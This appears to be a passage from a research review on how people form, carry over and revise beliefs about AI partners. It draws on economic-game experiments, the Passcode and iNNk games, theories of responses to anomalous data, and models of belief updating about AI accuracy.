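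The label made no significant difference to how quickly players agreed on a word, but whether the partner was actually GPT-4o or a human did. In games that ended in agreement, players needed an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with a human. Whatever the label, they also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when playing with GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model choosing words closer to theirs and so adapted less to its words. If so, they were revising their mental models during play. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest effect of the label, but its result agrees with the larger experiment's.

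### Expecting selfishness and exploiting kindness

Labels have clearer effects in economic games, where players' earnings depend on each other's choices. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which found that people try to exploit them and act more selfishly towards them than towards humans. A player may refuse to cooperate because she expects the AI to be selfish, or because she expects it to be kind and wants to take advantage, so researchers can't tell from her refusal alone which she expects.

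Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five such games online. Sometimes ChatGPT decided on behalf of the partner, a real person who still received the earnings. People who knew whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding treated the two differently in every game.

| Game and role | What the researchers measured | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
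|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender | Sent money to the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, receiver | Amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game | Chose the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | Amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People who cooperated less with ChatGPT in the stag hunt presumably doubted that it would cooperate. In this game, each player earns 8 if both cooperate, but a player who defects while her partner cooperates earns only 5, so she gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. The prisoner's dilemma can't show why people cooperated less with ChatGPT, because a player earns more by defecting whatever her partner does.

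The trust game shows that expectations are only part of the explanation. The receiver decides how much to give back if her partner sends money, so she doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. Receivers still returned slightly less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, had decided to send the money, even though a real person would get what they returned.

The coordination game is closest to Passcode. Both players choose one of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn, and each earns 5 if they match and 2 if they do not. Neither has any reason to be selfish, so players mainly have to judge whether ChatGPT will choose the same answer as a person would. Players' choices became less predictable when they knew ChatGPT was choosing, which suggests that they doubted its competence at this task. Their doubts were justified, because ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular option.

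Players' doubts about the AI's intentions were less accurate. After the games, participants rated AI slightly below humans for trustworthiness and cooperation, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet ChatGPT cooperated every time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports on a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Players there also wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less.

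The design of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment may have exaggerated the effect of labelling a partner as human or ChatGPT. Participants who were told which one was deciding made two choices in each game, one for a human and one for ChatGPT, which may have suggested to them that the choices should differ. Participants who were not told played much as people did with a human, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT.

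In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) asked about 600 people in Japan and about 600 in the United States what they expected their partners to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, 51% of the Americans expected an AI to cooperate and 59% expected a human to, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the Americans who expected cooperation, only 54% cooperated with the AI, compared with 71% with a human. Many Americans therefore took advantage of an AI they expected to cooperate.

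The difference was larger in a trust game where the second player chose after learning that her partner had cooperated. In this position, 34% of Americans cooperated with an AI and 75% with a human. In Japan the figures were 56% and 66%, which did not differ significantly. Americans who exploited an AI also felt less guilty about it than Japanese players who did the same, averaging 0.7 compared with 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

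*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study from Jaume I University in Spain, also recorded what players expected in the prisoner's dilemma. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a human, but in repeated games they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Players who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human, even though the agent was acting for a real person. The result for single games differs from that of Dvorak and colleagues, perhaps because the two experiments presented the partners differently.

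People can also have high expectations of an AI's reasoning and intentions. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a competitive three-player game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. Players who reason the game through, and expect the others to do the same, pick zero. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%.

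Eleven students picked zero against the AI systems. Six explained that the systems could reason their way to zero, while four expected them to cooperate by picking the same number and sharing the prize. Both systems picked 50, so any lower number would have beaten them, and a student could win with a wrong mental model of her opponents. The evidence that students played differently against AI is fairly weak, because everyone played against humans first and may have improved with practice. The difference in average picks was no longer significant when Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came first.

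An AI's behaviour can also matter more than its label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. People who knew they were playing with an AI cooperated with "fair" agents about as often as others did with humans. These agents balanced their own interests with the group's and occasionally broke a promise. People cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, even though they rated these agents as more trustworthy than humans. In a game that rewards exploitation, people may not treat an AI well even if they think its intentions are good.

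The results from the stag hunt and the coordination game are the most relevant to a game like Passcode. A guesser cannot gain by exploiting WordBot, but she can lose if she doubts its ability and ignores a good hint.

### Experience with other systems

The evidence that familiarity with AI makes people's priors more accurate is weak. Nearly half of Dvorak and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, but this did not significantly reduce the earnings they lost by treating it differently from a human. Attitudes mattered more, as people who thought AI was trustworthy lost less. But the study counted anyone who had tried ChatGPT even once as having used it, so the comparison is limited evidence about regular users.

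Experience with robots can raise or lower people's expectations of them. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but viewed them less positively, possibly because they had a more realistic idea of what robots could do. Yet the Japanese players in their own experiment were less inclined than the Americans to exploit an AI. So people's general opinion of robots is a poor guide to how they will treat one as a partner.

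None of these experiments tested which specific beliefs people carry over from one system to another. For instance, someone who regularly uses a chatbot might assume that WordBot remembers earlier rounds because the chatbot remembers earlier messages. To find out, researchers would have to ask players, before WordBot gives its first hint, about the systems they use and what they expect of WordBot.

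## How players explain an unexpected move

A player who starts with a wrong idea of her AI partner will eventually see a move that doesn't fit it. She can keep her original idea by dismissing the move as uninformative about the AI or by interpreting it to fit that idea. Psychologists have studied this most closely in people learning science, because experiments often contradict what students believe. Masnick, Klahr and Knowles, citing several earlier studies, note that contradictory evidence alone often fails to change the beliefs of both children and adults.

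### Eight responses to one odd hint

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, used examples from classrooms and the history of science to sort people's responses to data that contradict their theories into seven kinds. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, tested the list, found general support for it and added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. In a game, the AI's unexpected move corresponds to the data and the player's mental model to the scientific theory.

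A hypothetical example can illustrate all eight. A player has won several rounds by assuming that the AI's hints are close in meaning to the secret word. The AI then gives the hint "sour", she guesses wrong, and the game reveals that the word was "sweet".

| Response | What the player might think (constructed) | Accepts the hint as evidence? | Explains it? | Changes her model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
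| Ignoring | Nothing. She starts the next round. | No | No | No |
| Rejecting | "That was a glitch." | No | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty | "That may have been a glitch. I can't tell." | Undecided | No | No |
| Excluding | "My rule is for names of things. Tastes are another matter." | Yes or maybe | No | No |
| Holding in abeyance | "I can't see how 'sour' is close to 'sweet', but I'm sure there's a link." | Yes | Not yet | No |
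| Reinterpreting | "It meant a sweet, as in candy, and candy can be sour. So the hint was close." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peripheral change | "Its hints are close in meaning, except that it uses opposites for tastes." | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Theory change | "It gives words that people associate with the secret word, including opposites." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three questions come from Chinn and Brewer, who argue that other combinations of answers are psychologically implausible, since nobody would change a theory because of data they think are false. Their 1993 table covered only the other seven responses, so the row for uncertainty is inferred from its definition.

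Only the last response replaces the theory. A player who makes a peripheral change keeps her main belief and adds an exception to it. Similarly, some young children who believe the earth is flat and hear that it is round conclude that it is a flat disc. The two kinds of revision lead to different guesses. If the AI's next hint is "poor", the player who made an exception for tastes will think of "needy", while the player who changed her theory will also think of "rich".

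Rejecting evidence means something slightly different in a game than in a science class. Students who see two unequal weights land together can doubt what they saw. A player can't doubt that the AI hinted "sour", because the word is on her screen, but she can deny that the hint shows how the AI normally plays. The Passcode players who immediately blamed WordBot were rejecting its hints in this sense, and those who found a justification for useless hints were reinterpreting them.

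The first six responses all leave the player's model as it was, so her next guess will probably be the same whichever she chose. A researcher who has only a record of her guesses can't tell which response it was. Later, though, a player who is unsure about "sour", or is still waiting for an explanation, may remember the hint when she meets another opposite, while a player who has called it a glitch has less reason to think of it again.

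Keeping the old model can also be the right decision. Chinn and Brewer point out that a physics student shouldn't give up the laws of thermodynamics because a newspaper reports a perpetual-motion machine. A player who has seen forty helpful hints and one baffling one has good reason to wait for more evidence.

### What makes people change their theory

Chinn and Brewer think a person's response to evidence that contradicts her theory depends on what she already believes, whether she has another theory available, how good the evidence is and how carefully she thinks about it.

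Beliefs are harder to change when they are entrenched, meaning that they have a lot of evidence behind them, help explain many other things or meet a personal need. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992), 54 students read about the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Some read five pages of evidence for it, and others read about a single finding. All then read evidence against the meteor theory and a description of a rival volcano theory. Students who had read more evidence for the meteor theory were less likely to abandon it. This was sensible, because it explained nine of the eleven findings they had read about, while the volcano theory explained three. Similarly, a player who has seen an AI give synonyms for fifty rounds should be slower to accept that it gives opposites than a player who has seen it give synonyms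 for five.

People who know how experiments should be done are more likely to believe a good one, but they can also think of more reasons to dismiss a result they dislike. In an experiment by Gorman that Chinn and Brewer describe, people tried to discover a hidden rule after hearing that 20% of their results might be wrong. They often rejected results that contradicted their guess, apparently assuming these were the faulty ones. Many people who play with an AI have heard that AI makes mistakes, which gives them an excuse to dismiss any hint that doesn't fit.

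People also tend to keep a theory they know is faulty until they have a better one. Chinn and Brewer retell the story of a fourth-grade class who believed that sweaters produce heat. The children left thermometers inside sweaters for 15 minutes, and when the temperature didn't rise, they decided they hadn't waited long enough. They tried again overnight, then blamed cold draughts and sealed the sweaters in plastic bags. After several days they were running out of excuses, and one child wrote only that he didn't know why. The teacher then suggested that the heat might come from the human body, and after more experiments at least some of the children changed their minds.

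Evidence is more persuasive when it is credible and unambiguous. In another rule-discovery experiment that Chinn and Brewer cite, 91% of the people who got unambiguous evidence against their hypothesis switched to a correct or partly correct one, while most of those who got ambiguous evidence kept theirs. In Passcode, learning the target word seems to have given players credible, unambiguous evidence.

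Finally, people are more open to contrary evidence when they think about it carefully, which they tend to do if the matter affects them or they expect to defend their opinion. For instance, students who believed that everyone needs eight hours of sleep found arguments against this more convincing when they expected to discuss it with other students later. Players in a team of two have to defend their theories to each other all the time.

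These factors come from many separate studies, and some failed a direct test. In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993), 64 students read a well-supported account of the meteor theory and then one finding against it. Some also read about the volcano theory, which made no measurable difference to how they judged the finding or how far they lowered their belief in the meteor theory. Stronger evidence didn't help either, although the researchers had designed it to answer earlier students' objections. Of the 16 students who rejected the stronger evidence, seven attacked one of its two lines of research and ignored the other.

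The theory a student already preferred did matter. Chinn and Brewer counted a student as accepting the finding if she thought it was both valid and inconsistent with the meteor theory. Only 4 of the 32 firm believers in the meteor theory accepted the finding, compared with 6 of the 10 students who preferred the volcano theory. These groups were small, and because the students' own opinions determined which group they were in, the groups may have differed in other ways. But the believers resisted the finding even though few of the students probably cared much about dinosaurs.

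Chinn and Brewer suggest that a rival theory made no difference because most students don't urgently need to explain an extinction. A guesser in Passcode needs some theory of the AI's hints, so she may keep a poor one longer, and a better alternative may matter more to her than it did to the students.

### Twenty novices against a drawing AI

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the contradictory evidence and made sure people saw it, but during a game players have to notice it themselves. Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, observed this in the drawing game iNNk. One player sketches a secret word, such as "bus" or "donut", and a human partner tries to guess it before a neural network does. Because the AI was the pair's opponent, applying the results to AI partners is an inference.

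The researchers recruited 20 students who knew little or nothing about AI and put them in 10 pairs. Each round lasted up to 30 seconds, and the side that won more of six rounds won the match. Every pair played three matches and replayed any tied rounds, for a total of 247 rounds. The players talked as they played, and after each match a researcher asked them how they thought the AI worked. The researchers then matched the players' comments to their drawings, the AI's guesses and the result of each round.

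Villareale and colleagues described how the players' ideas changed using two terms from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. Assimilation means fitting new information into an existing idea. One pair believed from the start that the AI compared each sketch with stored examples. When it recognised a motorcycle sketch that looked nothing like a motorcycle, they concluded that the examples must be other people's drawings. Accommodation means changing an idea because new information doesn't fit it. A player in another pair first thought that the AI recognised patterns, then later decided that it narrowed down its guesses by how confident it was in each.

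It can be hard to tell the two apart. Villareale and colleagues also count it as assimilation when players revise an idea after a failure, as long as they are still working on the same idea. They called it assimilation when one pair went from thinking that the AI used the centre of the canvas to thinking that it used the corners, though someone else might reasonably have called this a change of mind.

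The pairs also differed in where their ideas came from. Six worked top-down, starting from something they already knew about, such as databases. The other four worked bottom-up, starting from what they saw in the game. Most of these novices therefore worked top-down, although earlier research on computer users had suggested that novices mostly work bottom-up.

Pairs that started from the same general idea reached different conclusions. Two of the top-down pairs decided that the AI's database held human drawings. They were essentially right, because the network had learned from 40 million sketches people had made for Google's Quick, Draw! game. Another pair won several rounds in a row with very simple sketches and concluded that the AI must be comparing them with photorealistic images. This was a reasonable explanation for their wins, but it was wrong.

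Villareale and colleagues also distinguish two styles of learning. Six pairs were systematic and built each new idea on earlier ones. Four were reactive and tended to start over with whatever had just happened. Four of the systematic pairs worked top-down and two bottom-up, while two of the reactive pairs worked each way.

When something didn't fit, players made sense of it by comparing the AI with one of three things:

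- **Other systems.** One player compared the AI to a chess computer that learns its opponent's moves.
- **Earlier play.** A pair who had lost a round noticed that the person in their sketch was smaller than the postcard, unlike in earlier rounds. They decided that the AI paid most attention to the largest part of a drawing.
- **Themselves.** One player reasoned that a human would never take a tiny drawing for a hot-air balloon, because balloons are huge, but that the AI only looks for the same pattern at any size.

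The systematic top-down pairs compared the move with earlier play, and the reactive bottom-up pairs compared it with other systems. But three of the four combinations of focus and style contained only two pairs each, so these links could easily be due to chance. Comparing the move with earlier rounds is still probably the safest of the three, because it uses evidence about the AI itself. A comparison with a chess computer can lead players to assume abilities that the drawing AI doesn't have.

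### One pair's three matches

The pair in the second session, who were bottom-up and reactive, lost several rounds early in the first match. One of them noticed that the AI "got zigzag and then immediately went to hedgehog", and wondered whether it was picking up on shapes. The pair began drawing the most recognisable part of each picture last, won several rounds in a row and concluded that the AI relied on basic, iconic shapes.

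In the second match they dropped this idea. They wondered whether the AI looked mainly at the centre of the canvas, so they tried drawing in the corners. They lost, and decided that it used the corners too. After another loss they concluded that it could predict what they would draw, because it had named the picture when they had barely begun. Before the match ended they found that drawing upside down seemed to fool it.

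They started the third match with more upside-down drawings and soon lost a round. "Oh, okay. So maybe it learned?" one of them said. They moved on to drawing in a single line and then to related symbols. In the last interview, they said the AI had learned their strategy, and one of them made the comparison with the chess computer.

The pair had first believed that the AI recognises shapes, then that it predicts, and finally that it learns its opponents' tricks. They based the last change on a single lost round. Villareale and colleagues describe a network that had learned from a fixed collection of sketches, and nothing in that description suggests that it was also learning from this pair. A simpler explanation is that the network could recognise some drawings even upside down. Another pair used the same trick, kept winning with it and concluded that the AI only understood drawings the right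 way up.

A third pair changed their minds in the opposite direction. After the first match they suspected that the AI was learning over time, but by the end of the third they had decided that it wasn't. They built on their earlier conclusions throughout and compared rounds they lost with previous ones. Villareale and colleagues didn't set out to measure whose ideas were accurate, so we can't tell whether this method helped. The second-session pair produced 11 ideas, compared with four in another session, but the researchers observe that having more ideas didn't necessarily mean having a better mental model.

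Partners who saw the same rounds could still disagree. In the first session, one player changed their account of the AI after considering the confidence percentage the game showed next to the AI's guesses, while the other gave the "same answer as last time".

The study's design probably caused some of the switching between ideas. If a pair thought a strategy had worked, the researcher asked them not to use it in the next match, to see how their ideas developed. The second-session pair may have dropped their theory about basic shapes partly for this reason. The researchers also had to infer the players' beliefs from what they said and drew.

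Villareale and colleagues noticed that players tended to change their mental models after failures, which they see as consistent with the Passcode study. But a loss in iNNk encourages players to think the AI is cleverer than they had assumed, because the AI wins a round by recognising the drawing. In Passcode, a player loses because she couldn't make sense of the AI's hints, so she may decide it is less clever. The iNNk pairs were also looking for what their opponent couldn't do, while a Passcode guesser wants to know what her partner means. Villareale and colleagues suspect that competition makes players think harder about an AI's limits, and they leave open whether people develop their mental models differently when they cooperate with an AI.

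### Does explaining an anomaly help?

The pairs in iNNk kept explaining the AI's moves to each other and to the researcher. Explaining a move could help a player see that her theory doesn't work, or it could help her explain the problem away. Two sets of experiments, neither involving games or AI, suggest that both can happen.

For Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, 275 adults tried to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. People tend to assume that the student with the higher mark ranks higher, or the one further above the class average. The true rule also took into account how spread out the marks were:

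*standing* = (*mark* − *class average*) / *average deviation*

The average deviation is how far a typical student's mark is from the class average. Suppose Sarah gets 85% in a class that averages 79%, and Tom gets 69% in a class that averages 65%. Sarah has the higher mark and is further above her class average, by 6 points to Tom's 4. But if the average deviation is 8 points in her class and 3 in his, her standing is 0.75 and his is 1.33, so Tom ranks higher. For anyone who expects the simpler rules to hold, this ranking is an anomaly. (The example printed in the paper has the two deviations the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

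Participants studied five ranked pairs of students, spending 90 seconds on each pair. Either one or four of the pairs contradicted the simpler rules, depending on the version of the task. Some participants had to type an explanation of each ranking, while the rest typed whatever they were thinking.

People who saw four anomalies moved further towards the true rule if they explained the rankings than if they only wrote down their thoughts. Among people who saw one anomaly, explaining made no significant difference, and the explainers did slightly worse. Among people who didn't explain, seeing four anomalies instead of one also made no significant difference.

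The main measure was fairly weak, because only two of the ten test questions distinguished the true rule from all three simpler rules the researchers had considered. Four contradictions out of five is also a much higher rate than most players would see, since WordBot gave opposites only occasionally.

*The Hazards of Explanation*, by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, is closer to that situation, because most of the examples fitted a pattern and a few didn't. In the first of two experiments, 240 people learned to sort descriptions of ten vehicles into two invented types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could get every answer right by memorising the colours. They could also use a pattern, in which one type suited cold climates and the other warm ones. The pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the other half, two of the ten vehicles were exceptions.

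When there were exceptions, people who explained why each vehicle belonged to its type learned more slowly than people who thought aloud. After 15 rounds, 52% of the explainers still hadn't sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of the others. The explainers had learned more than the others about climate and less about the colours, which would have given them the right answer every time.

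In the second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer with a few exceptions, while name and photograph always identified the individual. Participants who explained each answer as they went made more mistakes than those who expected to explain later, and the extra mistakes were mainly about the exceptions. The difference remained in the fifth and final round, after participants had seen the correct answers several times. When the patterns had no exceptions, explaining made no significant difference.

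Williams and colleagues think explaining makes people look for a broad pattern that covers the case in front of them, which would account for both sets of results. In the ranking task, a better rule covered every example, and people who looked for a pattern were more likely to find that rule. With the vehicles, no pattern about climate could cover the exceptions, and people who kept looking for one neglected the details that would have helped.

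Whether explaining an odd move helps a player should therefore depend on why the AI made it. If the AI hints "sour" for "sweet" because it tends to give opposites, there is a real pattern to find, and a player who has seen several such hints should benefit from asking why. If the hint is simply bad, she may invent a pattern or stretch her old explanation to cover it. The iNNk pair who decided that the AI had learned their strategy may have made this kind of mistake.

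In both the ranking task and the vehicle task, the comparison group, who only reported their thoughts, behaved differently from the people who explained. Researchers may therefore change players' mental models less by asking them to think aloud, as Gero and colleagues did, than by asking them how the AI works, as Villareale and colleagues did after every match.

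## How far a single success or failure moves a belief

A player who dismisses an odd hint as a glitch keeps her explanation of how the AI works, but she may still think a little less of the AI. Researchers can measure such changes by asking people, after each answer an AI gives, how likely it is to get the next one right. None of the experiments that do this uses a cooperative game, and they measure only beliefs about accuracy, which are one part of a mental model. But researchers can use a statistical rule to calculate how far each outcome should move such a belief, so they can tell whether people adjust too much or too little.

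### The Beta-Bernoulli rule

Suppose a player thinks that an AI gives a useful hint 80% of the time. One bad hint should hardly change her estimate if she has played with the AI for weeks, but should change it a good deal if 80% was a guess.

The Beta-Bernoulli rule puts numbers on this. It treats her prior as if it came from a set of earlier outcomes, which she may only have imagined. The prior has a mean *p*, the share of those outcomes that were successes, and a strength *S*, the number of outcomes. After some new successes and failures, her belief should be:

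*new belief* = (*S* × *p* + *successes*) / (*S* + *successes* + *failures*)

If *p* is 0.8 and *S* is 10, it is as though she had already seen eight good hints and two bad ones. One more bad hint would lower her belief to 8/11, or about 0.73, and one more good hint would raise it to 9/11, or about 0.82.

| Strength of a prior of 80% | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 53% |
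| 10 | 82% | 73% |
| 50 | 80% | 78% |

If a player expects an AI partner's hints to be good 80% of the time, a bad hint moves her belief further than a good one because she was expecting a good one. If the AI is in fact right 80% of the time, four small rises roughly offset one large fall. Each outcome also adds one to the strength of her belief, so later outcomes move it less. If she starts with a strength of 10 and only three of the next ten hints are good, her estimate should fall to 0.55, halfway between her prior of 0.8 and the 0.3 success rate she has just seen.

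The rule assumes that the AI, like a coin, has one fixed chance of success and that outcomes are independent, so their order makes no difference. The assumption of one fixed chance doesn't fit WordBot well, because its hints about food were much better than its hints about places. A player who knew this would do better to keep a separate count for each topic.

People often change their beliefs less than the rule requires, which psychologists call conservatism. After one bad hint, someone who moves 52% as far as the rule requires would lower their belief from 0.80 to about 0.76, instead of to 0.73.

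### Half as far as the rule

The figure of 52% comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 American adults used what looked like a single AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

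To apply the rule, the researchers needed to know the strength, *S*, of each person's prior. Before each task, they asked participants what they would think of the AI's chances if its next answer were correct, and what they would think if it were incorrect. Under the rule, the two estimates should differ by 1/(*S* + 1). A person who says 82% and 73% has a strength of about 10, while one who says 90% and 60% has a strength of a little over 2.

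Some people's answers were unusable. For example, someone might expect more of the AI after a mistake than after a success, which no value of *S* can explain. Under their strictest checks, Biswas and colleagues kept 3,430 updates, fewer than half. They calculated a slope that would be 1 if people changed their beliefs exactly as much as the rule predicts and 0 if outcomes had no effect. The slope was 0.52. It was between 0.47 and 0.49 when they used looser checks, or when they assumed a strength of 5, 10 or 20 for people whose answers they could not use.

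Most of these benchmarks came from the participants' own forecasts, so the result also means that people moved about half as far as they had said they would. They may have learned too slowly, or they may have overestimated how much an imagined mistake would change their beliefs. For example, if a person's prior has a strength of 20 but her imagined reactions imply a strength of 10, she will move 52% as far as expected after the first outcome, even if she follows the rule perfectly.

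### Carrying a belief into the next task

Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues carried part of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with one that was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues reasoned that a rational person would start each task afresh, since success with pictures is weak evidence of skill at grammar. Some of this carryover may be sensible, because an AI that is good at one thing is often good at others, as Kelly and colleagues found with their trivia quiz.

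The same pattern would appear if some people gave high numbers in every task. Participants did show lasting differences of this kind. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation went with a prior about 8 points higher. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was not statistically significant. This comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because each person changed task only twice, and their starting belief in the second task also affected their final belief in it.

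The random order of the tasks offers better evidence of carry-over. People expected more of the AI if it had just been accurate at another task. The researchers estimate that someone starting the travel task would expect about 5 points more after the picture task than after the grammar task. Because the order was random, a habit of giving high numbers can't explain that difference, so carry-over seems to be real but modest.

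### From belief to delegation

Participants who thought the AI was more likely to be right let it answer more often. Among people equally confident in themselves, those whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of delegating, enough to raise an even chance to about 55%. A 10-point increase in self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds. The two associations are fairly similar in size, although Biswas and colleagues call belief the main driver of delegation.

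Participants' beliefs were not assigned at random, so the link between belief and delegation may not be entirely causal. A participant who found the grammar task dull might have delegated more and told herself that the AI was good at it. If the link is causal, a single mistake should have little effect on delegation. For a participant who delegates half the time, a drop in belief from 80% to 76% would lower that rate to about 48%.

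### Reports that do not move

A slope of about a half could mean that everyone updates half as far as they should, or that some people update fully and others not at all. In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues published a reanalysis of the same data to find out which. Participants' reported beliefs did not change at all after 67.3% of trials and changed by less than five points after another 9%. The slope was 0.494 for all reports but 0.949 for those that moved, close to the slope expected under the rule.

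People were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected. If someone gives the AI an 80% chance of success, a success is 20 points from her expectation and a failure is 80 points from it. By the researchers' estimates, the odds that she changes her report are about 2.2 times as high after the failure as after the success.

Looking only at the reports that changed can make people seem better at updating their beliefs than they are. Suppose that, under the rule, three people should each lower their belief by 6 points, but they privately lower it by 1, 2 and 6 points, which is on average half as much as they should. If none of them reports a change of less than 5 points, only the third person's report will change. That report alone would make people seem to follow the rule exactly, and the three reports together could make it look as if people either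 ignore an outcome or respond to it correctly.

A person may also change her report in response to several outcomes at once. Someone who reports 80% through three mistakes and 60% after the fourth seems to have reacted strongly to one mistake, when she was reacting to all four. For reasons like these, the researchers use 0.949 only to describe the reports that changed, not to draw conclusions about how people learn.

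Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2021) handled this problem better in *Belief adjustment*, although their experiment did not involve AI. A computer secretly chose one of two urns, one with mostly white balls and the other with mostly orange ones. It drew balls from the chosen urn one at a time, and after each draw 245 students estimated the probability that it was the mostly white urn. The researchers used a single statistical model to estimate both how often students changed their answer and how far they moved when they did. Students changed their answer about half the time, by about 80% of the correct amount. Those who changed less often tended to make larger changes, as people would if they were catching up on earlier draws.

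Some of the students could also count the 1s in a grid of digits while they played. Counting earned them nothing, but it made them less likely to change their answers. A guesser who is busy thinking of words may similarly not stop to reconsider her view of her partner.

Rounding can hide small changes too. A player with a belief of 80% and a strength of 10 should move to 82% after a success. If she answers in multiples of five, she will say 80% both times, even though she updated correctly. The way people have to record their answers also matters. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) discusses experiments in which people track a changing probability, leave their estimate alone for many trials and then move it in a step. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) explains that in some of these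 experiments the slider started at the person's last answer, so recording a small change took some effort and leaving the slider there took none.

Rounding can't fully explain why some of Biswas and colleagues' participants never changed their report within any of the three tasks. On average, their reports were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the other participants' error fell from about 31 points to 21. Both groups saw equally surprising outcomes, so the participants who never changed their report either learned very little or stopped reporting what they had learned.

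### Which outcomes count for more

The Beta-Bernoulli rule gives every outcome the same weight, however long ago it happened. People don't seem to do this. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students sorted ships into types with the help of an automated aid. After each of the aid's 120 to 160 recommendations, the students estimated the chance that the next would be correct. The researchers tested eight accounts of how the students reached their estimates. Among students for whom one account was clearly the best fit, a version of the Beta-Bernoulli rule was that account for no more than 9% in any group.

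The most successful account used what psychologists call a delta rule:

*new belief* = *old belief* + *α* × (*outcome* − *old belief*)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *α* is the learning rate. Because *α* is constant, the latest outcome always carries the same weight, and the weight of older ones gradually shrinks. In the winning version, a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. She uses the slow estimate unless the two differ too much, which suggests that the aid has changed. In that case, she uses the fast one.

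In one group of students, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and students switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the gap between them reached 0.31 on average. With these settings, a person who starts at 0.80 and sees one failure has a slow estimate of 0.78 and a fast one of 0.52. The gap of 0.26 is too small to trigger a switch, so she answers 0.78. After a second failure in a row, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.34, which are far enough apart that she switches and answers 0.34. Students varied considerably, though, and in most of the groups the aid's reliability changed without warning, so it made sense to watch for sudden drops. WordBot, in contrast, played no worse in the tenth round than in the first.

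How far one result moves a belief may also depend on the difficulty of the task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people judge an AI as they would a person, taking failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence of low ability. However, an AI can fail at simple tasks and still do hard ones.

A later experiment found less sign of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. But before bidding, they had seen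 a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, which may have drawn their attention away from which diagrams it got wrong.

People may also learn less from an AI's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human.

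### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, so users can learn how well that confidence predicts accuracy, as well as how often the AI is right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this with 200 people, who each did 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed in each.

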